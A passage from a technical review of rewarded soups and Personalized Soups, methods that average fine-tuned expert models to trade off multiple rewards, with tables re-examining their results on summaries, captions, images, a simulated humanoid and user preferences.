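The completeness expert's summary, at λ = 0, mentions the killings, the vampires, and the no-go zones that the UN and the US embassy declared, but the length limit cuts it off mid-sentence. The soup's summary at λ = 0.4 says that the mobs "have killed nine people", mentions the no-go zones, and ends with a complete sentence. At λ = 0.8, the summary is "Malawi vigilante mobs have arrested suspected vampires, resulting in deaths and violence." The faithfulness expert's summary, at λ = 1, is only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

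These summaries show most of the trade-off. As the faithfulness expert's share grows, they generally get shorter and make fewer claims, and the last one mentions neither the no-go zones nor the vampires. A vague sentence can easily be faithful because it contains little that could be false.

Some soups include details found in neither expert's summary, such as the death toll of nine at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The soups also disagree about the arrests. From 0.5 to 0.8 the mobs arrest the suspected vampires, while at 0.9 the authorities arrest "suspected members", presumably of the mobs. At least one of these versions probably misreports the article, and the doubtful ones come from soups with a large share of the faithfulness expert. This is a single story, so it proves little, but all eleven summaries read as normal English and a reader would not notice the problem without comparing them.

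Rame and colleagues checked writing quality more broadly with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a separate language model and is high for garbled text. They computed it in two ways, one of them with GPT-2, and added a classifier that rates the quality of news writing. As λ moved from one expert to the other, the values stayed between those of the two experts. If averaging had damaged the model, the soups in the middle should have scored worse than both experts, as happened when Frankle and colleagues averaged networks trained separately from the start. The soups didn't, which is good evidence that they stay fluent. These measures don't test accuracy, since a sentence that says the wrong people made the arrests can still have a low perplexity.

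### Training for twice as long

Averaging depends on the experts staying close together, so rewarded soups might work only because the experts had trained so briefly. To check, the team doubled training from two epochs to four on the Reuters task, and from six to twelve on image captioning, and plotted the front of soups at several points along the way. The fronts stayed good throughout.

The test is too mild to support Rame and colleagues' conclusion that averaging needs only a shared pretrained starting point. The experts changed only their LoRA adapters, at a low learning rate, on one-sentence outputs, with a KL penalty pulling them back towards the start. Four epochs under these conditions may not move two experts very far apart, and the paper doesn't report how far they moved. A harder test would weaken the penalty or train until the reward stopped rising. The result is still somewhat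 reassuring for a developer who trains in a similar way, because it means the front doesn't depend on stopping at exactly the right moment.

### Two training runs against many

Hypervolume compares a full MORL front with a full front of soups, but there would be little reason to choose soups to save money if three or four MORL runs did nearly as well. Rame and colleagues therefore ask how many MORL runs it takes to serve users as well as soups of two experts do.

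They imagine users whose satisfaction is (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, with μ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each user gets the best of eleven soups, made from the two experts with λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The same user also gets the best of M policies trained with MORL, where the M training weights come from the same eleven values. The measure is the difference in satisfaction, averaged over all users and over every possible choice of M training weights:

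advantage(M) = E_μ[ best soup for μ ] − E_μ,choice[ best of M MORL policies for μ ]

On both summary tasks, MORL caught up with the soups only when M was well above two.

A made-up case shows how much of this comes from the measure itself. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other, and both rewards have the same constant curvature. Soups are then exactly optimal, and MORL finds the same policies. For a user with weight μ, a policy trained for weight p falls (p − μ)² short of the best possible satisfaction. That best averages 0.83 over all users, and the average shortfalls are as follows.

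| Policies on offer | Training runs | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven soups | 2 | 0.0008 |
| MORL, two weights drawn at random | 2 | 0.072 |
| MORL at 0.2 and 0.8 | 2 | 0.023 |
| MORL at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | 5 | 0.003 |

Averaging over every choice of weights includes very poor choices, such as 0 and 0.1, which serve most users badly. A developer limited to two runs would spread the weights out and lose about a third as much as that average. With five well-placed runs, the loss is 0.4% of the best possible satisfaction, which few users would notice. Because the soup and MORL fronts coincide here, random choices can't fully match the soups until M reaches 11, when they include every weight. When the fronts are similar, MORL will almost automatically need many more than two runs on this measure.

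The soups still do better in this example, with less than half the training of the five-run grid. Real fronts may also be less smooth than a parabola, which would favour a finer grid. But real users probably cluster around a few trade-offs instead of spreading evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer who knows where they cluster could serve them with a couple of MORL runs. For two rewards, soups seem to save a few training runs per task, with a small and uncertain loss of quality.

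With four rewards, soups should save many more training runs, since the MORL grid needs 286 and soups need four. The language experiments tested only one soup of this kind. For the assistant task, Rame and colleagues trained one expert on each of four reward models and averaged the experts equally, with λ = 1/4 for each. They scored the soup on all four rewards and took the result as confirmation that soups scale beyond two rewards, but they didn't test any unequal mix of the four experts. Three of the four reward models were versions of DeBERTa, and all four rated the adequacy of an answer. An equal average of four experts with nearly the same goal is close to an ordinary model soup, which Wortsman and colleagues had already shown to work for image classifiers.

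## Captions, images and a simulated walker: similar and opposed rewards

Apart from the two summary tasks, the text experiments paired rewards that measured nearly the same thing, which made averaging easy. Rame and colleagues also tested soups on image captions, image generation, locating objects in photographs, visual question answering and a simulated running humanoid, using rewards that ranged from very similar to nearly opposite. Soups generally matched or beat MORL when the rewards were similar and lost to it when they conflicted.

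### Captions scored by word overlap

The captioning experiments use COCO, a public collection of photographs with human-written captions. The starting model was ExpansionNetv2, a captioning network that its developers had already trained by reinforcement learning on CIDEr, a standard automatic caption score. Rame and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy for six epochs on each of several other scores.

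These scores compare a generated caption with human ones. BLEU1 measures what share of the generated caption's words appear in the human captions, and BLEU4 does the same for runs of four words. ROUGE measures how much of a human caption the generated one covers. METEOR also gives credit for synonyms, and CIDEr gives rare words more weight than common ones.

BLEU measures precision and ROUGE measures recall, so they can conflict over how long a caption should be. Suppose the human caption is "a brown dog catches a red frisbee on the beach". The caption "a brown dog" has perfect precision but covers only three of the ten human words. "A brown dog jumps to catch a bright red frisbee near the sea" covers seven of the ten, but only seven of its own thirteen words match. BLEU also penalises very short captions, which reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. Training on BLEU1 alone lowered the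 ROUGE and BLEU4 scores.

Soups of a BLEU1 expert and a ROUGE expert produced a front with the same shape and hypervolume (0.140) as MORL's. The soups were clearly better than MORL when BLEU4 replaced BLEU1, but MORL was better when the rewards were BLEU1 and METEOR.

Rame and colleagues link these results to how similar the scores are, judged by how training on one score changed the others. BLEU4 was more similar to ROUGE than BLEU1 was, and training on METEOR made all the other scores worse. So the soups' advantage shrank and then reversed as the rewards became less similar.

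Fine-tuning on CIDEr failed in a different way. The starting model had already trained on CIDEr, so a second round improved no score, including CIDEr. The team instead used the starting model as the CIDEr expert and averaged it equally with the BLEU1, BLEU4, ROUGE and METEOR experts. This five-way soup beat the starting model on every score except CIDEr. It is better evidence for soups with many rewards than the four-way language soup, because the scores differ more, but the team again didn't vary the weights to suit different users.

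Unlike the text experiments, the captioning tests include some repeated runs. The team trained two BLEU1 experts and two ROUGE experts with different random seeds, and the soups stayed above the straight line between the experts every time.

### Mixing weights, predictions and extra ingredients

Setting the mixing weights equal to the user's preference weights (λ = μ) came close to the best soup for weighted sums of BLEU1 and ROUGE, as did choosing λ on held-out images. In theory, λ = μ works when the two rewards have equal curvature, but the measured curves only partly fit that condition. As λ moved from the BLEU1 expert to the ROUGE expert, ROUGE followed a parabola while BLEU1 fell in a straight line. A reward should be flat near its peak, so the BLEU1 expert had probably stopped short of its peak. The success of λ = μ is therefore an observation about one pair of scores, and developers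 using other rewards should check it.

The team also scored the soups on metrics that none of the experts had trained on. Intermediate soups again scored above the straight line between the two experts' scores, although the formal guarantee doesn't cover such metrics. The best λ depended on which expert's reward was closest to the new metric. For example, BLEU2, which counts pairs of words, was highest with a small share of the ROUGE expert.

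Running both experts and averaging their predictions scored higher than averaging their parameters, but doubles the compute needed for each caption. By the earlier Taylor argument, the two methods should give nearly the same results when the experts' parameters are close, so the gap suggests that these experts were far enough apart to make the approximation less accurate.

Mixing weights can also be negative. If λ is the share of the ROUGE expert, λ = −0.2 gives

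θ = 1.2·θ_BLEU1 − 0.2·θ_ROUGE

which moves past the BLEU1 expert, directly away from the ROUGE expert. Rame and colleagues tried values of λ outside the range from 0 to 1 and concluded that a negative coefficient can push a reward down on purpose. That could be useful if the reward measures something undesirable. For an ordinary trade-off it should rarely help: if the BLEU1 expert really sat at the peak of its reward, moving past it would lower both scores.

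Interpolating between each expert and a MORL policy trained on an even mixture of BLEU1 and ROUGE improved the captioning front, so the original soups weren't strictly Pareto-optimal. Using the pretrained starting model in place of the MORL policy reached only a small part of the front.

The test also suggests a use for extra compute. With two rewards and enough compute for five runs, a developer could train the two experts and three MORL policies at different preference weights, then interpolate between neighbouring policies. Each straight segment is shorter, and the path of soups can bend towards the true front. This saves less training compared with MORL, but a user whose preferences fall between two trained policies still gets a model without another run.

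### Aesthetic scores and a safety score

The image experiment uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at each step, guided by a text prompt. The model has 2.2 billion parameters and was trained on 300 million captioned images. Both rewards score how attractive an image is. The ava reward was trained on ratings of 250,000 images, and the cafe reward on 3,500 real-life and anime images.

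Training was much simpler than PPO. The starting model generated 10,000 images once, and the team discarded the half that scored lowest on the chosen reward. They then trained a copy of the model on the rest, giving more weight to higher-scoring images and changing only 10% of the parameters.

The soups gave a better Pareto front than MORL. Training on ava also raised the cafe score, but the cafe expert did badly on ava. Still, soups that gave the cafe expert a weight of 10% or 20% beat the ava expert on both scores, so a soup was the better choice even for a developer who cared only about ava. The interpolated models' images stayed coherent, according to standard measures of realism and agreement with the prompt.

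In the parabola model, no soup can beat an expert on its own reward, because the expert sits at the peak. The ava expert evidently hadn't reached its peak, which is unsurprising after one round of training on a fixed set of images. The MORL policies had the same short training, so the soups probably beat them because averaging steadies undertrained models. That makes the result only weak evidence that the soups were near the best possible trade-offs.

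When the team added a third reward, for safety, the result reversed and MORL scored higher than the soup. The safety scorer compares an image with a list of unsafe words and estimates the probability that the image is safe. It conflicts with the aesthetic scorers because it flags poor images less often, so blurry or badly drawn pictures get higher safety scores.

### Object sizes and a running humanoid

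In visual grounding, a model reads a phrase such as "the cup behind the laptop" and draws a box around the object in a photograph. Rame and colleagues counted a box as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. They used accuracy on small objects (under 3% of the image), medium ones, and large ones (10% or more) as three separate rewards.

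The expert for small objects got worse at large ones, and interpolation made it possible to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. But neither interpolation nor MORL improved accuracy at every size. The equal soup of the three experts and the MORL policy trained on all three rewards both ended up about as accurate as the starting model. The three extra training runs produced an adjustable model, which is useful to someone searching aerial photographs for cars but not to someone who needs good accuracy at every size. Soups of experts trained on each size with ordinary supervised learning were significantly worse.

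In visual question answering, soups of a BLEU1 expert and a METEOR expert again gave a good Pareto front.

The humanoid runs in Brax, a physics simulator. Its reward is

R = velocity − α·Σₜ aₜ²

where aₜ is the action at time t, meaning roughly how hard the joints push, and α sets the penalty for effort. The risky expert trained with α = 0 and the cautious expert with α = 1. Both started from a policy that had already learnt to run with α = 0.1.

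The soups were above the straight line between the experts, but a MORL policy trained with α = 0.5 was slightly better than the front of soups. The overall pattern held when the learning rate and other settings changed. Interpolation worked for the humanoid but not for the simulated cheetah in *LEMUR*, probably because the humanoid experts started from the same policy, which could already run.

The main reason to use a soup here was to test the idea. Each fine-tuning run took about 20 minutes on one graphics card, so an eleven-point MORL grid would have taken under four hours.

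### Why opposed rewards hurt

Rame and colleagues offer two explanations. Experts trained on opposed rewards may move further apart, and averaging may then stop working. Opposed rewards may also differ more in curvature, which loosens the bound in Lemma 3.

These explanations predict different failures. If every reward is a parabola, every soup lies on or above the straight line between the experts. Mismatched curvature can therefore make soups worse than MORL, but not worse than picking an expert at random. A soup that falls below the line needs another explanation, and distance is the obvious candidate. In the 2023 experiments, soups did worse than MORL but weren't reported to fall below the line, so mismatched curvature would be enough to explain the losses. The paper measures neither curvature nor distance, so this is a guess.

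The claim that similar rewards favour soups also rests on only three pairs of captioning scores and one image experiment, and the team judged similarity partly from the same training runs. The humanoid result doesn't fit the claim well, since both of its rewards encourage speed and MORL still did slightly better than the soup.

The proposed remedy is to train on all the rewards together first. For the three image rewards, a developer would train one MORL policy, fine-tune three experts from it, one per reward, and average them. Rame and colleagues leave this as a suggestion. It needs four training runs instead of three, and in the parabola picture it helps only if short training, or a KL penalty measured from the new start, keeps the experts near that start. An expert trained all the way to the peak of its reward ends at the same place from any start, so the straight line between two such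 experts would not change.

### Later tests on diffusion models

Soups have since become a common baseline in image generation. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), for example, compares its new method with a soup of four experts based on Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo. Two papers from 2025 give enough numbers to check the soups against the straight line, but their results conflict. Neither reproduces the clear win over MORL reported in 2023.

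Cheng, Doudi and colleagues (2025) report the worse result in *Diffusion Blend*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older open model, on ImageReward, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and on VILA, which measures attractiveness. They trained on 25 prompts about coloured objects and tested on 1,000 similar ones. They set λ = μ throughout, and all three soups they tabulated fell below the straight line on both rewards.

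For a user who weights the two rewards equally, the starting model scored −0.18, the equal-weight soup −0.08, and a MORL policy trained for that user 0.24. The soup achieved about a quarter of the MORL policy's gain over the starting model. Each expert alone also scored higher than the soup, with 0.14 for the VILA expert and 0.12 for the ImageReward expert.

The rewards weren't opposed, either. The changes were small: training on ImageReward lowered VILA from −0.14 to −0.17, and training on VILA raised ImageReward from −0.22 to −0.19. Similarity between rewards therefore can't be the full explanation.

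*MapReduce LoRA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports milder results on newer models. The image experiments used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev with three rewards. GenEval checks whether the right objects appear in the right number, colour and position, PickScore predicts which image people would prefer, and OCR checks whether text is spelt correctly. The video experiments used HunyuanVideo, with one reward for visual quality and one for motion quality.

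The next table compares equal-weight soups of two experts with the average of the two experts' scores, which is the expected score from picking either expert with equal probability.

| Starting model | Rewards | Average of the experts | Equal soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ImageReward, VILA | 0.11, 0.15 | −0.12, −0.04 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval, PickScore | 0.845, 22.61 | 0.85, 22.55 |
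| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | GenEval, OCR | 0.805, 0.796 | 0.82, 0.838 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | PickScore, OCR | 22.58, 0.825 | 22.53, 0.861 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval, PickScore | 0.80, 22.81 | 0.83, 22.83 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval, OCR | 0.79, 0.832 | 0.79, 0.899 |
| FLUX.1-dev | PickScore, OCR | 22.78, 0.847 | 22.83, 0.916 |
| HunyuanVideo | visual, motion quality | 4.09, 1.43 | 4.13, 1.43 |

On the newer models, the soups scored about the same as a coin toss between the experts on most rewards, but 0.04 to 0.07 higher on OCR. Under the parabola picture, an equal soup should beat the coin toss by a quarter of the gap between the experts' scores. The OCR gain on FLUX is close to that, while GenEval and PickScore show almost no gain. Small differences in GenEval mean little, since Chen and colleagues scored only 553 cases.

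On Stable Diffusion 3.5, a single MORL policy did about as well as the GenEval and OCR experts on their own rewards, while an equal soup of all three experts did much worse. The experts reached 0.93 on GenEval and 0.934 on OCR, the MORL policy 0.91 and 0.942, and the soup 0.79 and 0.805. The soup beat MORL on PickScore, with 22.28 against 22.07, though both were far below the PickScore expert's 23.36. The same pattern held on FLUX. The comparison slightly favours MORL, because Chen and colleagues trained it for as many steps as their own method, which trained for about twice as long as the soup's experts.

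Longer and stronger training may explain much of the difference from 2023. The earlier image experts trained once on a fixed set of images and changed a tenth of the parameters, so they stayed close together. Later experts trained by reinforcement learning on fresh images until their scores rose a lot, such as from 0.68 to 0.93 on GenEval. That gives experts more room to drift apart and MORL more chance to find a good compromise.

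The training data may matter too. When Cheng and colleagues trained on 550 varied prompts instead of 25, the equal soup's gain on the training prompts rose from 32% to 57% of the gain from their own method, which runs both experts and mixes their outputs. The soup fell further behind with more rewards. The average gain from mixing outputs was 3.3 times the soup's with two rewards, 6.4 times with three and 8.2 times with four.

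How the adapters are averaged is another possible cause. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes two recipes for merging LoRA adapters on FLUX.2, a more recent image model. One averages the complete corrections exactly, by stacking the two adapters into one of twice the rank. The other averages the A and B matrices separately, which gives

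¼(B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)

This does little harm when the adapters are two checkpoints from one run, because all four products are similar. With separately trained experts, B₁A₂ and B₂A₁ may be meaningless, and each expert's own correction counts for a quarter instead of a half. The soup would act like a weakened version of both experts, much as the Stable Diffusion 1.5 soup did. Cheng and colleagues describe theirs only as a weighted average of the fine-tuned parameters, so this is only a possible explanation.

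Chen and colleagues also come closest to testing the 2023 remedy. They train the experts, average them, add the average into the starting model, and train new experts from there, repeating this several times. Each round also resets the KL penalty so that it is measured against the newly merged model. The improved shared start comes from a soup instead of a MORL run, but the idea is still to train for less time from a better compromise.

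After four rounds on FLUX, the equal soup scored 0.89 on GenEval, 22.95 on PickScore and 0.957 on OCR, better than both of their MORL policies on all three rewards. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 it nearly matched MORL on GenEval and OCR and beat it on PickScore. Those soups trained for longer than the one-round soups, but Chen and colleagues also compared schedules with the same total number of steps. Using ten rounds instead of one raised GenEval by about 12%, OCR by 11% and PickScore by 1.6%. With ten rounds, the experts trained only briefly between merges, so these gains support the idea that distance between experts causes much of the loss. However, the runs are no longer independent, since every expert has to wait for the others at each merge.

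## Personalized Soups: experts combined for users with conflicting tastes

Most of the soups so far traded one reward against another. But a user usually wants several things from an assistant at once, such as a short, warm answer in plain words, and the next user may want the opposite of all three. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) designed the method in *Personalized Soups* for this situation. They posted the paper's first version in October 2023, four months after *Rewarded soups*, and the figures below come from that version.

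*A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (2025) groups the two methods together, and they do share the same approach. Personalized Soups adds a different test, with opposed preferences and human judges. It also adds a baseline that rewarded soups hadn't been compared with, a single policy that is given the user's preferences in its prompt.

### Six preferences and eight kinds of user

Jang and colleagues wrote six preferences as short instructions and arranged them in three opposed pairs.

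| Dimension | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | easy for an elementary school pupil to understand | only a PhD student in the field could understand it |
| Informativeness | concise and to the point | very informative, with no background left out |
| Style | friendly, witty and funny, like a close friend | unfriendly |

Each user picks one option from every row, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 types of user, each with a three-letter label. An AAA user wants a short, funny answer fit for a child, and a BBB user wants a long, cold, highly technical one.

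The two options in each row contradict each other, but a user chooses only one, so no soup has to combine them. The averaged experts come from different rows. They can still conflict, since jokes and explaining a technical term to a child both make a concise answer longer, but much less than "concise" conflicts with "very informative". Rame and colleagues had found that soups did worst compared with MORL when the rewards conflicted, so Jang and colleagues were testing averaging in an easier case. Averaging the two expertise experts, for a reader between primary school and a doctorate, would have been a harder test.

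Real users also don't have three-letter labels, and they care about some preferences more than others. Later work tries to infer the mixing weights from behaviour. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses a person's choices between pairs of outputs.

### From GPT-4's choices to a merged model

The starting model was Tulu-7B, an open model built on LLaMA-7B and already trained to follow instructions. It wrote answers to 10,000 training prompts, and GPT-4 compared them in pairs, judging by one preference at a time. The same two answers could therefore get opposite verdicts, with the shorter one winning on conciseness and losing on informativeness. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) reused these comparisons and, after removing duplicates, had 8,959 for the elementary-school preference.

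Jang and colleagues trained reward models on GPT-4's choices and added neutral and negative examples to the training data, meaning answers that ignore the preference or go against it. Without these, a reward model for conciseness would see only pairs in which both answers were written to be brief. It would learn to tell a brief answer from a slightly briefer one, but might never learn that a rambling answer is bad.

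They then trained one expert per preference with PPO, in six runs. The reward models and experts were all LoRA adapters, each trained for one pass through the 10,000 prompts. In early trials, training the reward model for longer hadn't improved the final policy.

For each user, the developer averages the parameters of the three experts that match the user's tastes. For a BAA user, these are the PhD expert, the concise expert and the friendly expert. With equal mixing weights, the merged model keeps only a third of each expert's change to a parameter, unless the other two experts moved that parameter in the same direction. The merged model could therefore show all three tastes only weakly. Shi and colleagues found a similar effect in a small network, where averaging diluted what each expert had learnt.

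### Prompted MORL and the other rivals

The most important competing method is Prompted MORL, which Jang and colleagues also built. It trains a single policy for all eight types of user, with the user's three preferences written in the prompt and the three matching rewards optimized together. This is a preference-conditioned policy that takes preferences as sentences instead of numbers.

Two of the four other baselines were unchanged Tulu-7B and Tulu-7B trained with ordinary RLHF to give answers that people generally prefer. A third, preference prompting, put the preferences in the unchanged model's prompt and needed no training. For the fourth, multitask fine-tuning, GPT-4 picked the best of several answers for each single preference, and Tulu-7B learnt to imitate the chosen answers across all six preferences. Some of those answers could come from the larger Tulu-30B.

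### How the judges scored the answers

The evaluation used 50 prompts that the team had filtered and edited from Koala, an existing test set. They include "Explain sarcoidosis to me" and a question about whether online casinos are legal in India. For each prompt and user type, a judge compared two methods' answers on one preference at a time and could declare a tie. The team then combined the three verdicts into one win, loss or tie. If two verdicts can outvote the third, an answer can win overall while ignoring one of the user's three preferences.

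GPT-4 judged every pair of methods on 50 prompts for each type, or 400 comparisons. A group of 24 crowdworkers judged 30 for each type, or 240. The win rate leaves out ties:

win rate = wins / (wins + losses)

A method's average win rate is the mean of its win rates against the five other methods. In the human evaluation, "Both are bad" counted as a tie, so cases where neither method wrote a usable answer are excluded from the score. Of the 240 human comparisons between Personalized Soups and Prompted MORL, 87 were ties of either kind.

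The team also published win rates for single preferences, but these don't isolate the effect of each preference. The win rate for "elementary", for example, is the average over the four user types that include it, and a soup can win those comparisons by being concise.

### GPT-4 favours the soups and people favour Prompted MORL

With GPT-4 as the judge, Personalized Soups had an average win rate of 55.23%, compared with 52.49% for Prompted MORL. With crowdworkers as judges, Prompted MORL had the higher rate, 58.70% compared with 55.29%. In direct comparisons between the two methods, GPT-4 chose Personalized Soups in 174 of 328 decided cases (53.0%), while crowdworkers chose Prompted MORL in 86 of 153 (56.2%).

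Neither lead is large enough to show which method is better. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least as uneven as GPT-4's would occur about three times in ten, and one at least as uneven as the crowdworkers' about one time in seven. These probabilities are calculated as if every comparison were independent, but the same 50 prompts recur for every user type, so the real uncertainty is larger.

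GPT-4's preference for the soups also comes mostly from one type of user, who wants expert, concise and unfriendly answers. For this type, the soups won 25 of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 10, but the crowdworkers preferred Prompted MORL by 10 to 7. Across the other seven types, the soups won 149 of GPT-4's comparisons and lost 144.

The human judgments deserve more weight than GPT-4's because GPT-4 also supplied the comparisons used to train the reward models. A method could therefore score well by learning GPT-4's idea of what counts as friendly or suitable for a child. Prompted MORL was trained on the same comparisons, so this doesn't obviously favour the soups over it, but it makes GPT-4's scores poor evidence of what people would like.

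Another weakness is that Jang and colleagues chose their final models on the same 50 evaluation prompts they used for the final comparison. They saved checkpoints during PPO training and kept the one with the highest average reward on those prompts. The unchanged Tulu-7B and preference prompting had no checkpoints to choose from, so the trained policies' lead over them is probably somewhat too large. The comparison between soups and Prompted MORL should be less biased, because both had this advantage.

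### Two sets of human results

In the first version, the human win rates in the main text disagree with the detailed counts in the appendix for 10 of the 15 pairs of methods. The worst case is ordinary RLHF against preference prompting. The main text gives RLHF a win rate of 52.7%, but the appendix total is 82 wins and 98 losses, or 45.6%. The appendix's breakdown of that total by user type instead adds up to 114 wins and 66 losses, or 63.3%.

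The counts by user type are enough to recompute every average. The table gives the results in percent beside the published human averages.

| Method | GPT-4, from the counts | People, main text | People, from the counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-7B, unchanged | 44.0 | 42.4 | 41.1 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Preference prompting | 51.7 | 44.7 | 43.8 |
| Multitask fine-tuning | 53.6 | 52.2 | 57.5 |
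| Prompted MORL | 51.8 | 58.7 | 57.2 |
| Personalized Soups | 55.2 | 55.3 | 54.2 |

The head-to-head result between soups and Prompted MORL is the same in both places, so human evaluators' mild preference for Prompted MORL stands, but the position of multitask fine-tuning does not. Jang and colleagues wrote that soups outperform multitask fine-tuning, which they found notable because earlier work on merging had treated multitask training as the upper limit. Soups do win the direct comparison, by 174 to 152 under GPT-4 and 78 to 65 under human evaluators. But in the human counts, multitask fine-tuning has the highest average of the six methods, and soups come third.

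The GPT-4 results contain a smaller error. Multitask fine-tuning beats Prompted MORL by 157 to 147, but the percentage printed next to these counts, 48.37%, is Prompted MORL's win rate. Correcting the error lowers Prompted MORL's average from 52.5% to 51.8%, about the same as preference prompting.

This experiment suggests that soups, Prompted MORL and multitask fine-tuning all gave users more of what they asked for than the unchanged model or ordinary RLHF did, but it is probably too small and untidy to rank the three.

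### What personalization cost in general helpfulness

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which answer it generally preferred, without mentioning any of the six preferences. Ordinary RLHF came first, as expected, since it was the only method trained for general preference. Personalized Soups, Prompted MORL and multitask fine-tuning were about level with the unchanged Tulu-7B, and preference prompting was clearly worse.

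The personalized models did no worse than the model they started from, but they missed the improvement that RLHF would have brought. Some of this shortfall is deliberate, because half of the eight types want an unfriendly answer and half want one that only a doctoral student could follow, and a judge who doesn't share those tastes will mark both down. A developer could add a seventh expert, trained on general helpfulness, to every soup, but each of the other experts would then count for a quarter instead of a third, making the tastes even fainter.

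### Two new styles and the claim about cost

The team then added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, for a total of four styles and 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 user types. They trained two new experts for the soups and kept the other six unchanged, but had to retrain prompted MORL on all 16 types. GPT-4 preferred the soups in 59.06% of decided comparisons, up from 53.0% with eight types.

Chance is unlikely to explain the result this time, since there were up to 800 comparisons. But the judge was again GPT-4, whose judgments of these two methods had already differed from people's, and no humans evaluated the 16 types. Prompted MORL may also have had too little training. Jang and colleagues limited policy training to one pass through the 10,000 prompts, and if the second run had the same limit, each type got half as much training as before.

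Jang and colleagues conclude that soups scale linearly, as O(n), and Prompted MORL exponentially, as O(2ⁿ). Their count is correct if n is the number of pairs of opposed preferences, because each new pair adds two experts but doubles the number of user types.

| Opposed pairs | Experts for the soups | User types |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 |

Personalized Soups needed more training runs than Prompted MORL, which uses one policy for all user types. Prompted MORL took one run for eight types and another for 16, while the soups took six runs and then two more. The soups would save many runs if each user type needed its own policy, as in the MORL grids of the earlier experiments.

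Prompted MORL's compute would grow exponentially if its single run needed a fixed amount of training on every user type, because each new pair of conflicting preferences doubles the number of types. If the policy can instead learn once what "concise" means and apply that to combinations it has never seen, compute grows far more slowly. Language models generalise across instructions like this fairly well, so the second possibility seems at least as likely. The paper doesn't test this directly by training Prompted MORL on some of the 16 types and measuring it on the rest, and it gives no compute figures for either method. In a 2026 comparison, Lee, Cho and Park found that a conditioned model needed the fewest resources of the methods they tried, although that model wasn't Prompted MORL.

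A better argument for soups is that adding a new expert, such as a sarcastic one, doesn't change the experts that other people already use. Retraining a shared policy might change its behaviour for everyone, so the developer would have to test all the old combinations again.

### Sixteen answers about a banana

The paper shows the soups' answers to one prompt, whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, for all 16 types of user, and the answers clearly differ. The soup for a child who wants a short, friendly answer writes "Just eat it and enjoy its deliciousness!", while the one for an expert who wants detail and no friendliness writes about phylogenetic classification.

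Some soups don't reflect all the tastes they were built for. The two that should be both expert and sassy read like dry textbook entries, and the one for a child who wants a concise, unfriendly answer is polite. This may be because averaging three experts weakens the effect of each, but one prompt isn't enough to establish this.

Many of the answers are also wrong. In one, a banana is neither a fruit nor a herb. In another, the ancient Greeks and Romans sent love letters inside bananas. The friendly, informative answer for children turns into garbled capitals halfway through. Rame and colleagues found that their soups stayed fluent, but their soups summarized a given article in one sentence, while these wrote up to a paragraph from memory. Personalized Soups doesn't include the single experts' answers to the same prompt, so we can't tell whether the problems came from the averaging, PPO,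 or the limits of a 7-billion-parameter model. The preference judgments wouldn't have caught the factual errors, because they covered level, length and tone but not truth.

### Later tests

The method has since become a standard baseline in research on personalization. The most informative test is in the paper on a competing method, *PAD* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). PAD leaves the language model unchanged and uses a separate reward model to steer the choice of each token towards the user's preferences. It needs no new training for a new user, but it makes generation two to three times slower and uses an extra 17 gigabytes of memory.

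They rebuilt the baselines on Llama-3-8B, a stronger model than Tulu-7B, and used three new goals: helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. All methods weighted the three goals equally. They tested on the prompts Jang and colleagues had used and on a second set, HelpSteer2. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the unaligned model's, and three reward models scored the answers, one for each goal. The table gives averages over the three goals, with the win rate from GPT-4's comparisons first and the reward models' score second.

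| Method | Jang and colleagues' prompts | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned model | –, 0.32 | –, 0.17 |
| MORL | 33%, 0.68 | 58%, 0.43 |
| Rewarded soups | 59%, 0.63 | 51%, 0.43 |
| Personalized Soups | 81%, −0.09 | 68%, 0.09 |
| Preference prompting | 76%, 0.18 | 60%, 0.06 |
| PAD | 78%, 0.85 | 69%, 0.70 |

The two measures gave opposite results on the first set of prompts, where GPT-4 ranked Personalized Soups highest of the methods in the table and the reward models ranked it lowest. The low reward-model result comes mostly from helpfulness, where the soup scored −0.72 against 1.06 for the unaligned model, even though GPT-4 preferred the soup for helpfulness in 72% of comparisons. A second reward model for helpfulness also scored the soup well below the unaligned model, at 0.38 against 0.63.

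The contrast between the two soups is more surprising. They merge parameters in the same way, so the difference must lie in the experts. A likely explanation is that the rewarded soups experts trained on the same reward models that later scored them, or on similar ones, while the Personalized Soups experts trained on comparisons made by GPT-4. Each method would then score best under the evaluation that most resembles its training signal. The MORL policy also fits this pattern, with the second-highest reward score on the first set and by far the lowest win rate under GPT-4. No human judged these answers, and if this explanation is right, a developer can't use the table to determine which soup real users would prefer.

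Preference prompting did better here than in 2023. It came within 5 points of Personalized Soups on the first set and within 8 on the second, and got a higher reward score on the first. In 2023, the soups had beaten prompting 176 to 144 with GPT-4 as the judge and, in the appendix counts, 92 to 75 with human judges. Newer models follow instructions about tone and length more reliably than Tulu-7B did, so training experts for such preferences probably helps less now. Soups would still make sense for goals that users can't easily express as instructions.

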